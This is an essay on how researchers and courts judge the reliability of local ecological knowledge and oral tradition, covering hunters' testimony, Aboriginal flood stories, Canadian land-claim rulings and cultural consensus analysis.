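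Skill can make even a large decline in an animal population harder to see. Early-Capistrán, Solana-Arellano and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying local ecological knowledge to model historical abundance of long-lived, heavily-exploited fauna*, studied men who had fished for green turtles at Bahía de los Ángeles, on the Gulf of California in Mexico. The best fishers knew where turtles gathered and almost always went there, so they could still make very large catches while the population as a whole was falling. A fisher who judged the turtle population by his own catch would have received quick and clear but incorrect feedback.

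### Seeing a change and explaining it

Suppose that ten hunters regularly visit a cliff where seabirds nest. All ten say that there are fewer birds than there used to be, and eight say that the missing birds have moved elsewhere. They largely agree on both points, but their evidence for the two is very different. Each can see that there are fewer birds, but the cliff looks the same whether the missing birds have died or left. To know that the birds have moved, someone would have to find them in their new home or follow them at least part of the way.

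The hunters are also unlikely to discover that they are wrong about where the missing birds have gone. A hunter who expects to find birds at a colony learns at once that he was wrong if the ledges are empty. But he can believe for the rest of his life that the missing birds are nesting beyond his hunting grounds, because continuing to see fewer birds fits that explanation as well as it fits the alternative.

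If the birds have moved, there may be as many as ever, and people have no reason to kill fewer of them. If they have died, the hunt may have to shrink, so the hunters share an interest in believing that the birds moved. A survey that found no new colonies would count against that explanation if it covered enough of the coast.

Ferguson and Messier found the same kind of inference among caribou hunters. When caribou became scarce in one area and soon afterwards common in another, hunters sometimes concluded that the animals had moved from the first to the second. They may have been right, but the animals could also have left the first area for a third while others arrived in the second from somewhere else. The researchers excluded such claims from their maps but kept hunters' ideas about the ecological causes of population change, which biologists could then investigate.

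Hunters can have good evidence for an explanation. The 81-year-old in Ulukhaktok who said that belugas came to feed had seen them moving back and forth near the shore rather than travelling through, and he knew what the hunters had found in the whales' stomachs. That is strong evidence about what the whales were doing there, but weaker evidence about why they began to appear in large numbers after 2000, because there may have been plenty of char before then. When asked about the recent increase, a 55-year-old man began his answer with "I can guess" and mentioned that there had been many small fish the previous year.

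How someone asks about causes also matters. Fazey and colleagues worked with people who managed a wetland in Australia, including cattle graziers who had lived there for many years. The managers had used their knowledge to help decide when to release water into the wetland, but they were generally reluctant to predict how it would respond to hypothetical floods. A short description left out much of what they would normally look at before making a judgment. An interviewer who insisted might have got an answer, but it would not have drawn on much of what the managers knew.

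### Errors of memory

Testimony about the past also depends on memory, and remembered events can be hard to date. Many Inuit on Baffin Island had no calendars until the 1970s, so the caribou researchers first asked each man where he had lived, in order, and then matched his moves to events dated in written records, such as the opening of a trading post or the end of the Second World War. They could date childhood memories by what the boy had been doing. For example, a man who remembered seeing caribou while his mother carried him on a summer hunt was probably between two and five at the time. The researchers aimed to date each observation to within three years.

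The results agreed well with the archives. In 1985, Paulassie Pootoogook recalled that two relatives living at Nettilling Lake had supplied him with plenty of caribou meat and skins in 1944. The Cape Dorset trading post's diary for May 1944 records that two members of the Pootoogook family had just returned from a year at the lake with skins and meat.

In another case, hunters correctly remembered what they had been told about restrictions that were missing from the legal record. Several men from the Pangnirtung area recalled that the police had restricted caribou hunting in the second half of the 1940s. The law set no such limits until September 1949, so the men all appeared to have misdated the restrictions by about five years. The researchers then found a letter of March 1947 from a senior official to the Hudson's Bay Company, which showed that the authorities had been pressing traders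 and families to keep hunters away from Nettilling Lake well before the law changed.

Ferguson and Messier found no case in which a hunter got a year or another fact wrong without expressing some doubt himself. But these men's communities had recommended them, and the researchers had already removed answers they considered unreliable, so it would be unwise to expect the same accuracy from an ordinary interview.

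Many of the men could describe individual hunting trips from up to 60 years earlier if caribou had been scarce at the time. When there had been more caribou than their families needed, they remembered the period only in general terms.

Slow change was particularly hard to track. Men who had watched caribou numbers change gradually over several decades sometimes could not say when or where the important changes had happened. Hunters who had left for five to ten years to work in another settlement did better, because on their return they could compare the land with what they remembered. So although frequent contact helps a lot in learning how animals behave, it may make a gradual decline in their numbers harder to notice.

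A similar problem arises between generations through shifting baseline syndrome, the tendency of each generation to take the state of nature it first knew as normal. If fish become scarcer over a century, each new generation of fishers thinks of a smaller number of fish as normal, and nobody alive has seen the whole decline. In Arraial do Cabo, a fishing town in Brazil, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers recognised that one species of shark had been overfished, whereas beginners thought it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. The beginners may have accurately reported everything they had seen.

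Older people commonly have a higher baseline for the environment, or perceive more change in it, than younger people do. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of how people of different ages saw environmental change. Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 (86%) fit this pattern. If age made no difference, we would expect about 32. The pattern was strongest for fisheries and other depleted resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

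These numbers show how often older and younger people differ but not by how much, because Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result without regard to its size or statistical significance. They also suspect that fisheries researchers who found no effect of age may have been less likely to publish. Many of the studies used an indirect measure, asking people how much change they had noticed. A 25-year-old who reports little change over ten years and a 70-year-old who reports a great deal over fifty may both be right. A difference between generations also doesn't show who is mistaken about the past, since older people may remember it as richer than it was.

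Researchers can sometimes test this where older witnesses are still alive. At Bahía de los Ángeles, commercial fishing drove the green turtle almost to extinction between the early 1950s and the 1980s, but scientists only began to monitor the bay in 1995. Early-Capistrán and colleagues asked former turtle fishers about their catches, using events in the fishers' lives to help them remember dates. They converted the answers into catches per unit of fishing effort, allowing for changes in boats and gear. Because exceptional catches could hide the decline, they concentrated on typical ones, even though people may not remember these as accurately.

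The reconstructed catch rates agreed with official fisheries statistics, which existed for 1962 to 1982. The team then used older memories to estimate the number of turtles before large-scale fishing began, and to date the steepest decline to between 1960 and 1980. A biologist who used the first survey, from 1995, as the baseline would have mistaken an already collapsed population for a normal one.

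## Passing knowledge on by word of mouth

The turtle fishers of Bahía de los Ángeles could describe catches from the 1950s because they had made them. No one alive remembers the 1850s, so knowledge that old depends on everyone who has passed it on, most of whom are dead. Societies without writing have found several ways to keep their stories from changing, and some researchers believe that a few stories have preserved accounts of real events for 10,000 years.

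### How people keep a story accurate

The simplest way to keep a story from changing is to restrict who may tell it. *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast* (Nunn and Reid, 2015) reports that Aboriginal Australians often stress that a story must be told properly, which includes settling who has the authority to tell it. Having fewer narrators means fewer competing versions, but a story can be lost when the last person entitled to tell it dies.

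Fixed wording helps too. If a singer forgets a word, the gap is noticeable, and any replacement has to fit the rhythm. Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, also learned texts with the words in rearranged orders. In one arrangement, they recite each pair of words forwards, backwards and forwards again. A slip in one arrangement is likely to clash with another. The historian David Henige, who doubts most claims for very old traditions, notes in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe* (2009) that Vedic scholars also used writing, and that it probably saved some texts when memory failed.

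Many Aboriginal songs follow an ancestral being across the land from one named site to the next, so the order of the sites helps people remember the order of events. Nunn and Reid (2023), in *Evidence that the Oral Stories of First Nations Australians May Be Thousands…*, describe a spear-thrower that the anthropologist Donald Thomson saw in the central Australian desert in 1957. Thomson thought the carving on it was decoration until Tjapanangka, the leader of the group he was staying with, explained that it was a map of 49 named waterholes. Anyone who learned the map wrongly might die of thirst, so an error would soon have been discovered. Misremembering an ancient flood carries no comparable danger, so errors in a story about one are less likely to be noticed.

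For stories of that kind, the most important safeguard may be relatives whose duty is to check the telling. In many parts of Australia, a story belongs to a patriline, a line of descent from father to son. Suppose a man has learned such a story from his father and grandfather. His father's sister's children, who belong to their own father's patriline, are the story's "managers". When the man teaches the story to his son, these cousins have to check that the son knows it as the man, his father and, if he is still alive, his grandfather tell it.

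If the man wrongly places a waterhole east of a hill, his son will repeat the mistake, but a cousin who has heard the grandfather's version can correct it. When the son later teaches his own children, the managers' line checks them too. Each check therefore covers three or four generations, and someone besides the teacher judges whether the pupil has learned the story.

This cross-checking across generations cannot catch an error that all the elders share, because the cousins know the story from the same family. Some societies were said to punish people for getting a text wrong. Henige raises the possibility that the offenders had refused to adopt a revised version, rather than departed from the original, and an outsider cannot tell which. Nunn and Reid themselves warn against assuming that people had the same arrangements thousands of years ago.

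### How long a detail can last

Suppose people pass a story on 400 times, once per generation, over about 10,000 years. If each telling has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting error into a detail, such as the name of a drowned island, the detail survives with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. If relatives correct 95% of these errors before the next generation learns them, the chance falls to 0.05% per telling, and the detail survives with probability 0.9995⁴⁰⁰, or about 82%.

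Both rates are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on how many errors relatives catch. The detail survives 45% of the time if they catch 80% of errors, but only 13% of the time if they catch half. A whole story is much harder to preserve than a single detail. Even when relatives catch 95% of errors, a story with ten details that can each go wrong independently has only a 14% chance of keeping all ten intact.

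The calculation assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, that nobody restores a lost detail by luck, and that checkers never mistakenly change a correct version. Its least realistic assumption is probably that there is always somebody to learn the story. Henige cites a simulation study suggesting that a small family line has only about an even chance of lasting beyond three generations. Checking cannot preserve a story whose last owner dies without an heir, so a story could last for hundreds of generations only if other families knew it and could take it over. An epidemic might also kill the owners and the managers together.

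On the other hand, a few details could survive without any checking. If people started with a thousand details and 2% survived for 10,000 years, about twenty would still be accurate. But nobody could tell those twenty from the other 980 without outside evidence.

### Stories of a drowned coast

Scholars have generally thought that memories of particular people and events last no more than 500 to 800 years, because narrators embellish a story to keep it interesting, and the original eventually becomes unrecognisable. Nunn and Reid think that some Australian stories are more than 7,000 years old.

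About 20,000 years ago, ice sheets held so much water that the sea was about 125 metres lower than it is today. The ice then melted, and the sea reached roughly its present level around Australia about 7,000 years ago. Nunn and Reid collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the coast, all about a time when land now under water was dry. In one from South Australia, an ancestor called Ngurunduri chases his two runaway wives along the coast and sees them walking across to Kangaroo Island. He makes the sea rise, drowning them and permanently flooding the passage.

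Nunn and Reid dated this story by working out how far the sea would have to fall before someone could make the crossing. From charts of the sea floor, they estimated 32 or 33 metres for people without boats and 35 metres for a complete land bridge. They then used a published reconstruction of past sea levels to find that the sea last stood that low between 10,080 and 10,950 years ago. In their 2023 article, they used depths of 28 to 32 metres instead, which gave dates between 9,800 and 10,650 years ago.

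Other stories are vaguer. It is unclear which part of Spencer Gulf the accounts of its flooding describe, so the sea could have been 22 or 50 metres lower, and the possible dates run from 9,330 to 12,460 years ago. At two of the 21 places, the events could have happened with the sea at about its present level, and Nunn and Reid classed those stories as recent. For the others they give an overall range of 7,250 to 13,070 years ago, although their upper estimate for one place, near Cairns, is 13,310. Each date is the latest that someone could have seen what the story describes.

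### Memory, inference or invention?

A date calculated in this way does not show that a story is a memory. The sea was once 125 metres lower, so all the shallow sea floor around Australia used to be dry land. A story that a particular bay was once a hunting ground will therefore match the geology, and the calculation will give it an ancient date, even if the narrator invented it recently. The match would be stronger evidence if the story had stood a real chance of being wrong.

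People might also have inferred from the landscape that the sea had risen. Nunn and Reid acknowledge that this has happened with craters, since some Aboriginal stories connect falling stars with craters that formed hundreds of thousands of years ago, long before anyone lived in Australia. They doubt that people would do the same with coasts, because it is not clear that anyone would see a coastline as flooded land unless the sea had actually risen. Their argument is hard to accept for an island like Hinchinbrook, which in places is less than a kilometre from the mainland. It is more persuasive at Cape Chatham in Western Australia, where a plain is said to have stretched to rocks about nine miles away, which would have required the sea to be at least 55 metres lower.

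Henige suspects that some flood stories have a more recent origin. Every story in Nunn and Reid's collection was written down only after European settlement began in 1788, and missionaries who translated the Bible into Aboriginal languages usually began with Genesis, which includes Noah's flood. Narrators could have adapted that story to their local bay. Nunn and Reid have a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. They point out that Noah's flood recedes and the land returns, whereas in the Australian stories the sea stays where it is.

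A single Aboriginal story could also have spread around the continent, with each community adapting it to its own coast. Nunn and Reid find this less plausible than separate local origins, according to Long Now's *10000 years of oral narrative*. The stories differ a good deal in their characters and events, but versions of one story might also differ that much after thousands of years.

Selection is a further problem, because Nunn and Reid looked for stories about flooding rather than sampling all coastal stories and counting how many were right. However, they say they know of no Aboriginal stories in which the sea falls and exposes new land. If people had invented changes to the coast at random, some stories should describe this. This is probably their best argument, though a sudden flood may make a better story than a retreating sea.

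Even if the stories began as memories, people needed a reason to go on telling them for 7,000 years after the sea stopped rising. Nunn and Reid argue that people kept telling them because knowing the land was evidence of a right to it. The Indindji people of Queensland still had a name, Mudaga, for a place now under the sea between Fitzroy Island and the mainland. Learning about Mudaga would have been part of learning about their country, even when no one could go there any more.

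Nunn and Reid admit that nobody can ever prove that the stories recall the rising sea. By 2023 they had found similar stories from more than thirty places, but more examples of the same kind do not answer these objections, though a different kind of detail might. In *The Archaeology of Orality*, Hamacher, Nunn and colleagues (2023) studied Tasmanian traditions, written down by colonists in the 1830s, in which the ancestors of the Palawa, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, arrived by land before the sea formed behind them. According to UniSC's *Tasmanian Aboriginal oral traditions among the oldest recorded narratives in the world*, people could last have walked to Tasmania at least 11,960 years ago, and more likely about 12,425 years ago.

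The same traditions include a bright star near the south celestial pole, the point around which the southern sky appears to turn. The researchers identify it as Canopus, which is now far from the pole but was close to it about 14,000 years ago. Nobody could have inferred this from the coast or taken it from Genesis. The argument depends on the identification of the star, which rests on notes that colonists made nearly two centuries ago. If that identification is right, the star is better evidence of a very old memory than any of the flood stories alone.

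### An earthquake and two lost ships

Researchers can date one event in North American oral history almost to the hour. The Cascadia fault, which runs from Vancouver Island to northern California about 80 kilometres offshore, produced an earthquake of roughly magnitude 9 at about nine in the evening on 26 January 1700. The date comes from Japanese records of a tsunami that arrived without any shaking, and tree rings from drowned cedars on the American coast confirm the year.

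Two geologists made an early comparison between local stories and the fault by treating a story of the Makah people of Washington State as history, and found that it fitted the geology of the area, according to Hakai Magazine. *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake* (2005), by Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues, later compared 40 native stories from along the coast, nine of which contained enough information to estimate a date. In 1913, for example, Annie Miner Petersen, who was 73, said that her grandfather had met an old woman who survived the flood as a girl. The water had left the girl up a tree, and she broke her back when she fell, which left her with a hump for the rest of her life.

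To turn such accounts into dates, the researchers assumed that a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years, that people remember nothing before age five, and that nobody lives past 100. Petersen's account then puts the flood between 1690 and 1805. All nine ranges include the years from 1690 to 1715, and the average of their midpoints is 1690.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The ranges are 176 years wide on average, so they could easily overlap by chance, and the researchers already knew the correct date. Four of the nine stories mention only flooding, which a tsunami from a distant earthquake could have caused. Henige also objects to assuming lifespans of up to 100 years, since careful studies have found practically no genuine centenarians in earlier times. A lower limit would make some of the earliest possible dates later.

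The narrators' descriptions are better evidence than the dates. In 1964 Louis Nookmis, an 84-year-old chief of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation on Vancouver Island, said that the land shook, he thought at night, and that a big wave then killed the people of Pachena Bay, while those who lived on high ground survived. He cannot have learned this from geologists, who did not yet know that the fault could cause great earthquakes. A tsunami from Alaska had struck the island shortly before he was recorded and may have influenced his account of the wave, but it would not explain why he said the ground shook first.

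Most of these accounts had passed through about ten generations or fewer before someone recorded them. If each generation had a 1% chance of getting a detail wrong, that detail would survive ten generations about 90% of the time without any checking. The Cascadia stories are therefore good evidence that people can preserve the outline of a disaster for two or three centuries, but they do not help much in judging claims that stories have lasted 10,000 years.

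Inuit testimony about Sir John Franklin's expedition went through an even shorter chain of retelling. Franklin left England in 1845 with two ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, to look for a route through the Canadian Arctic, and nobody who went into the ice with him returned. In 1854, Inuit told the explorer John Rae that a large party of white men had starved to death and that some had eaten the dead. They had not seen the bodies but had heard about them from people who had, and they sold Rae silverware and other objects from the ships. Many people in Britain refused to believe them, including Charles Dickens, who attacked their testimony in print. In the 1990s, researchers found cut marks on the crew's bones that supported the Inuit account.

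Inuit also told searchers in the 1860s and 1870s that one of the ships had sunk off the west coast of the Adelaide Peninsula, well south of where the crews had abandoned both ships in 1848. One man, Puhtoorak, said he had been on board. In 2014, Canadian searchers found the *Erebus* in that area. They knew roughly where to look from the testimony, and a piece of ironwork on a nearby island then led them to the wreck.

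The discovery confirmed that the witnesses were right, but it did not test 165 years of oral transmission, because visitors had written down the key accounts within about 35 years of the expedition. Searchers found the *Terror* in 2016 after a first-hand report from Sammy Kogvik, an Inuk member of another search team, who mentioned that he had once seen something like a mast sticking out of the ice.

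### Oral history in Canadian courts

Judges who hear Indigenous land claims must decide from the available evidence who occupied a place before Britain claimed it. In most of British Columbia that means before 1846, so no eyewitness is alive to testify. Nearly all oral history is hearsay (a witness's report of what someone else said), which courts usually exclude.

The leading decision is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997). The Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples had offered the trial judge, Allan McEachern, their *adaawk* and *kungax*, formal histories and songs that link families to their territories. People perform them at feasts, where guests can dispute details. McEachern heard this evidence but gave it no independent weight, partly because it mixed fact with belief. The Supreme Court replied that the same is true of most oral history, so a judge who reasoned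 this way would always undervalue it. It held that courts must place oral history "on an equal footing" with documents. According to EBSCO's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, this was one of the two main reasons the court ordered a new trial.

A judge who gives oral history equal footing does not have to believe it. Roness and McNeil explain in *Legalizing Oral History* that Indigenous claimants bear the burden of proof and must show that they more probably than not used and occupied the land at the relevant time. The Supreme Court later added, in *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), that courts may admit oral history only if it is useful and reasonably reliable, and that judges should not give it more weight than it can reasonably support.

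Documents need scrutiny too. The University of Saskatchewan's *Cowichan Tribes v Canada (AG), 2019 BCSC 1922* (2019) records a ruling that an expert's reliance on a historical document is some evidence that the document is reliable, but not enough to establish it.

The Tsilhqot'in case shows how a court can assess reliability. The claim covered about 440,000 hectares in the interior of British Columbia, and the trial took 339 days spread over more than five years, according to Lawson Lundell's *Aboriginal Title Declaration Dismissed For Now*. In 2004, during the trial, Justice David Vickers set out what he wanted to know before he heard oral history. The community had to explain how it preserves its histories, who may tell them and how it guards against mistakes. Each witness then had to say who had taught them the history and what reputation that person had. Those two questions would be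 equally useful for judging a claim about an AI model that people repeat without its source. Vickers stressed that his rules were for this case and not a template for others.

In 2007 Vickers did not declare that the Tsilhqot'in owned the land, although he thought the evidence supported their title to a large part of it. The Supreme Court of Canada granted the declaration in 2014.

Some scholars think courts still misunderstand oral histories. The anthropologist Andie Palmer objects that in *Delgamuukw* the Supreme Court treated the moral obligations in oral histories as tangential to establishing what happened. But if a narrator has a duty to tell a history correctly, that duty is part of the reason to believe it, and a judge who ignores it may be discarding evidence of reliability. Napoleon (2014) criticises courts for treating oral histories as cultural artefacts, and describes how McEachern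 responded in *Delgamuukw* when a Gitksan witness, Gwaans, presented her *adaawk* as evidence that her people owned the land.

Indigenous peoples also challenge one another's histories. When the Cowichan claimed land near the mouth of the Fraser River, the neighbouring Musqueam opposed them and called three oral history witnesses of their own. The Cowichan asked for and were granted a "trial within a trial" to decide whether those witnesses were reliable enough to be heard (Sharvit and Wilson, 2026, *Cowichan Tribes et al Admissibility of Oral History Evidence*). In 2025 the court recognised Cowichan title to part of the land, and the Musqueam criticised how the court had treated oral history.

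## Checking one knowledge holder against others

A judge can hear both the Cowichan and the Musqueam and decide between them. Researchers who record what hunters and fishers know have no judge, so they ask several people who know the same place the same questions and compare the answers. The comparison is of little use unless those people know the subject well and the researchers question them in a way that reveals mistakes.

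### Finding out who knows

Published studies often leave out how the researchers chose their experts. Davis and Wagner (2003), in *Who Knows?*, reviewed ten widely cited articles on local knowledge and found that only three explained this. In one of them, researchers at Lake Racken in Sweden asked the 73 households with crayfishing rights who was especially knowledgeable about crayfish. They also checked who had led the local fishing association and ended up with ten experts. But they did not report how many recommendations a person needed to qualify.

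Interviewers for Davis and Wagner's own project telephoned people with lobster licences around two bays in Nova Scotia and asked them who, other than themselves, knew the most about the local fishing grounds. The 286 people who completed the interview named 138 people around one bay and 136 around the other, and the person named most often received 17 recommendations. The researchers shortlisted anyone whom at least two people had named first or at least three had named in any position, which left 53 around one bay and 27 around the other.

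A researcher who asks a few contacts for names may end up with a single circle of friends, so the project drew a random sample of licence holders around one bay and tried to reach every licence holder around the other. People could not nominate themselves, and one friend's nomination was not enough to put anyone on the shortlist. The researchers wanted three independent observations to support each claim, and they looked for at least five experts in each community because some would decline to take part.

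Reputation is still only a rough guide to knowledge. Davis and Wagner had expected fishers to name many retired colleagues, but among the people named three or more times, only 11% around one bay and 22% around the other had retired. The fishers surveyed by telephone all still held licences, so they may have thought first of the people they met on the water. A researcher who wanted to know where cod spawned in the 1960s would probably need a list with more retired fishers.

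Requiring three observations also has a drawback, because it can exclude what only one person knows. Davis and Wagner accept that such knowledge may be perfectly sound, but they expect managers to dismiss it as an anecdote. The requirement suits things that many people have had a chance to see, such as where herring gather every spring, but not rare events, which may have only one witness. Searchers who applied it strictly would not have acted on Sammy Kogvik's report of a mast sticking out of the ice, and might not have found HMS *Terror*.

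### Interviews, reviews and field trips

Once researchers know whom to ask, they have to decide how. Huntington describes four methods, which are good at catching different errors.

In a semi-directive interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but lets the other person lead the conversation. This helps answer questions the researcher would never have thought to ask. During a group interview about beluga whales in Alaska, the elders began to discuss beavers, and Huntington wondered whether to steer them back. One of them then explained that beavers dam the streams where some salmon spawn, and belugas eat salmon. A conversation also lets people notice when they are talking about different things, such as salmon and herring.

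A questionnaire puts the same questions to everyone, so it is better for finding exactly where people disagree, and it produces answers that researchers can count. However, it will not reveal when everyone misreads a question in the same way.

Researchers can also hold a workshop at which hunters and scientists interpret existing data together, or go into the field with the hunters. Both methods are good at exposing assumptions. Scientists who counted bowhead whales from the Alaskan coast in the late 1970s assumed that all the whales passed within sight of them and stopped travelling when the ice closed in. Inupiat and other Eskimo whalers, who travelled on the ice themselves, had seen whales at times and places the count left out. After working with them, the scientists added listening equipment and aircraft to the census.

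The order of the steps also matters. If researchers interview people separately first, they can see how many give the same account without having heard anyone else's. A group review can then deal with contradictions. For example, two hunters who seem to disagree about where seals gather may be describing different months. They can quickly establish this together, but an outsider might never guess it. Huntington recommends group reviews partly because, without them, the researcher has to decide who is right.

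Returning the results to the community, as the walrus researchers did in Nunavik, can also catch the researcher's own mistakes, such as a mistranslated word or a map dot in the wrong bay. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they will probably accept a map that fits what everyone already believes.

Researchers often stop interviewing when new people add little to what they have already heard, a point known as saturation. Davis and Wagner think this is a sound principle but point out that few projects have the time or money to reach saturation. Reaching it shows only that more interviews with similar people would produce similar answers.

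### Scoring people without an answer key

With any of these methods, the researcher still has to judge how much weight to give each person. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) worked out how to calculate this weight using cultural consensus analysis, which estimates both the shared answers and each person's competence from the pattern of agreement alone. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare this to working out a test's answer key while grading the people who took it.

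The idea is that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, because a question usually has one right answer. People who guess agree with others only by chance. So someone who often agrees with everyone else probably knows more than someone who rarely does.

For yes-or-no questions, the model supposes that each person either knows the answer or guesses, with an equal chance of guessing yes or no. A person's competence score is the probability that they know the answer to any given question. Suppose that two people, A and B, have scores *a* and *b*. The probability that both know the answer is *ab*, and in that case their replies must match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, so their replies match half the time. Their match rate *M* is therefore

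*M* = *ab* + (1 − *ab*)/2,

which rearranges to 2*M* − 1 = *ab*. Two people who always guess will match on half the questions, and the formula correctly makes the product of their scores zero. If each question has *L* possible answers instead of two, the left-hand side becomes (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

One pair of people gives only the product of two scores, but a third person makes it possible to separate them. Suppose A, B and C answer 50 yes-or-no questions about the animals around their village. A and B match on 41 questions (0.82), A and C on 37 (0.74), and B and C on 34 (0.68). The formula gives

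*ab* = 0.64, *ac* = 0.48 and *bc* = 0.36.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.853, so A's score is about 0.92. Dividing 0.64 and 0.48 by A's score gives about 0.69 for B and 0.52 for C, without anyone having checked an answer against the forest.

The scores then determine how much each person's reply should count. Someone with a score of *a* knows the answer with probability *a* and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right, so their reply is correct with probability (1 + *a*)/2. That makes A right 96% of the time, B 85% and C 76%. Suppose A says there are otters in the river, and B and C say there are not. If there are otters, the probability of these three replies is 0.962 × 0.154 × 0.240, or about 0.035. If there are none, it is 0.038 × 0.846 × 0.760, or about 0.025. If the chance of otters was 50% before anyone was asked, it is now about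 59%, so A's reply narrowly outweighs B's and C's combined.

The result is fragile with so few people. If B and C had matched on 36 questions instead of 34, and the other match rates had stayed the same, the scores would have been 0.84, 0.77 and 0.57, and the probability of otters would have fallen to 29%. Chance alone would typically change the number of matches by about three. B and C might also have gained two extra matches by discussing a few questions beforehand, and A would then have looked less competent without making more mistakes.

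A larger group makes the scores more stable. Ten people form 45 pairs, which gives 45 match rates for estimating ten scores. No set of scores will fit all 45 exactly, so a computer looks for the set that fits best. Romney and colleagues calculated from the model that nine people with an average score of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. If the average is 0.5, it takes 23 people.

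Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They gave 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, and calculated each student's score twice, once from agreement alone and once from the answer key. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. The method also recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. With only four of the students, two good and two poor, it recovered 37.

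The one question the method got wrong when it used all 41 students' answers was whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. Most of the students thought so, but the star was Kirk Douglas. The calculated probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a researcher without the answer key would have had no reason to suspect that question more than the others.

### What the scores assume

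The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, each question has a single answer that applies to everyone in the group. Second, people reply independently, so their answers match only because they know the same thing or happen to guess alike. Third, the questions concern one subject, and each person is about equally competent on all of them. A single score would be misleading for a hunter who knows where caribou cross a river but not why the herd has shrunk.

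Researchers can partly check these assumptions. If they hold, one set of positive scores should explain nearly all the agreement in the group. Factor analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, gives the strength of each pattern as an eigenvalue. Researchers often require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second. For the students, it was five times as large.

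In a Guatemalan town, this check distinguished beliefs that people shared from beliefs they didn't. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, a single pattern dominated, and the average score was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, a distinction common in Latin American folk medicine, the two strongest patterns were about equal, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that the town had no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although a researcher who took the majority answer for each disease would have reported one.

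A group can also contain two traditions with different answers. Fishers who use nets and fishers who use lines might consistently disagree about which fish are common, because they catch different species. Later versions of the method allow for this by estimating which set of answers each person shares. Gürkan and Suchow combined one of these versions with a neural network, so that it can also predict a group's judgments of things its members were not asked about.

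Shared answers can pass the check and still be false. Romney and colleagues designed the method for anthropologists, who often want to know what a group believes. If everyone in a village calls a plant by a certain name, that is its name there, but they could all agree that the plant cures fever and be wrong. The students' shared answers were accurate because most of the students had learned their general knowledge from accurate sources. When they had picked up the wrong actor's name, their shared answer was wrong.

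### Can consensus replace a survey?

Counting animals in a rainforest is slow and expensive, so it would be useful to be able to validate local people's estimates without a survey. In *Predicting animal abundance through local ecological knowledge*, Braga-Pereira, Mayor and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers can do this with consensus analysis, which uses agreement among local people as evidence that their estimates are accurate.

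The team interviewed 323 people, all but two of them men, in villages in the Brazilian and Peruvian Amazon. They began with residents they knew to be knowledgeable and asked each person to suggest others. Interviewers spoke to each person separately, showed them colour plates of the animals, and asked whether each species was absent, or present in low, medium or high numbers, within about five kilometres of the village. The study covered 101 species, though interviewers asked about 35 in a typical village.

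The interviewers also included an animal that did not live in the area, to test whether people were answering truthfully. This question is fairer than asking hunters something they could not know, because anyone familiar with the forest can say that an animal is absent. It also gives consensus analysis a question with a known answer, which the method otherwise lacks. The article's results do not include people's responses to it.

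The researchers counted a personal score above 0.6 as high consensus, and 79.6% of the people they interviewed scored above that. The average score was also above 0.6 in every village. The standard for individual species was much looser, and counted consensus as high if the standard deviation of the answers was smaller than their average. A species would easily pass if a third of a village said its numbers were low, a third medium and a third high.

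Some of the results suggest that people agreed because they had seen the same animals. Consensus was higher for species that are large, sociable and active by day. It was lowest for the jaguarundi, a solitary and secretive wild cat, and the crab-eating raccoon, which is nocturnal. If people had been repeating village opinion, their agreement would be less likely to depend on how easy an animal is to see. Consensus was also higher for animals that people hunt often, but this is harder to interpret, because hunters both see and talk about these animals more.

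Other results suggest that people agree partly because they talk to one another. People in smaller villages agreed more, which Braga-Pereira and colleagues attribute to information spreading easily there. Experienced hunters did not score higher than people with little experience, which the team thinks may be because everyone in a village shares stories about hunting. The way the team chose participants may also have contributed, since an inexperienced hunter whom others recommend is probably unusually well informed. If people's answers depend partly on what they have heard from one another, thirty matching answers can't be counted as thirty separate observations.

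Agreement cannot reveal an error that everyone makes for the same reason. Suppose a nocturnal animal is common around a village where everyone hunts by day. The hunters would all say it is rare, and their agreement would raise their competence scores. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals at night, could show that they were wrong.

The best evidence that these villagers' estimates were accurate is that, in an earlier study, estimates from the same villages closely matched survey counts made along fixed routes through the forest. But this does not show that consensus among villagers could have replaced the survey. That would require the estimates on which people agreed most to be closer to the counts than those on which they agreed least. The 2024 article does not make that comparison.

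An older study from Bolivia comes closer to a direct test. In *Evaluating indices of traditional ecological knowledge*, Reyes-García, Vadez and colleagues (2006) asked adults in 13 villages of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Amazon, about the ecology of ten wild plants, such as whether mahogany flowers are red, green or white. The researchers scored each person's answers in two ways, by how often they matched the group's most common answer and by how often they matched published botanical data. Among the 375 adults with complete data, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.56.

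The two scores would have ranked people identically if the most common answer had always matched the botanists' answer, so the group must have favoured a different answer on at least some questions. The botanists may have been wrong on some of these, since a local plant name may cover more than one species, or a plant may flower at a different time in a different place. Ten questions are also very few. Even so, a correlation of 0.56 is far below the 0.93 that Romney and colleagues found among their students, so the method's success with a general knowledge quiz does not guarantee that it will work as well for knowledge of plants.

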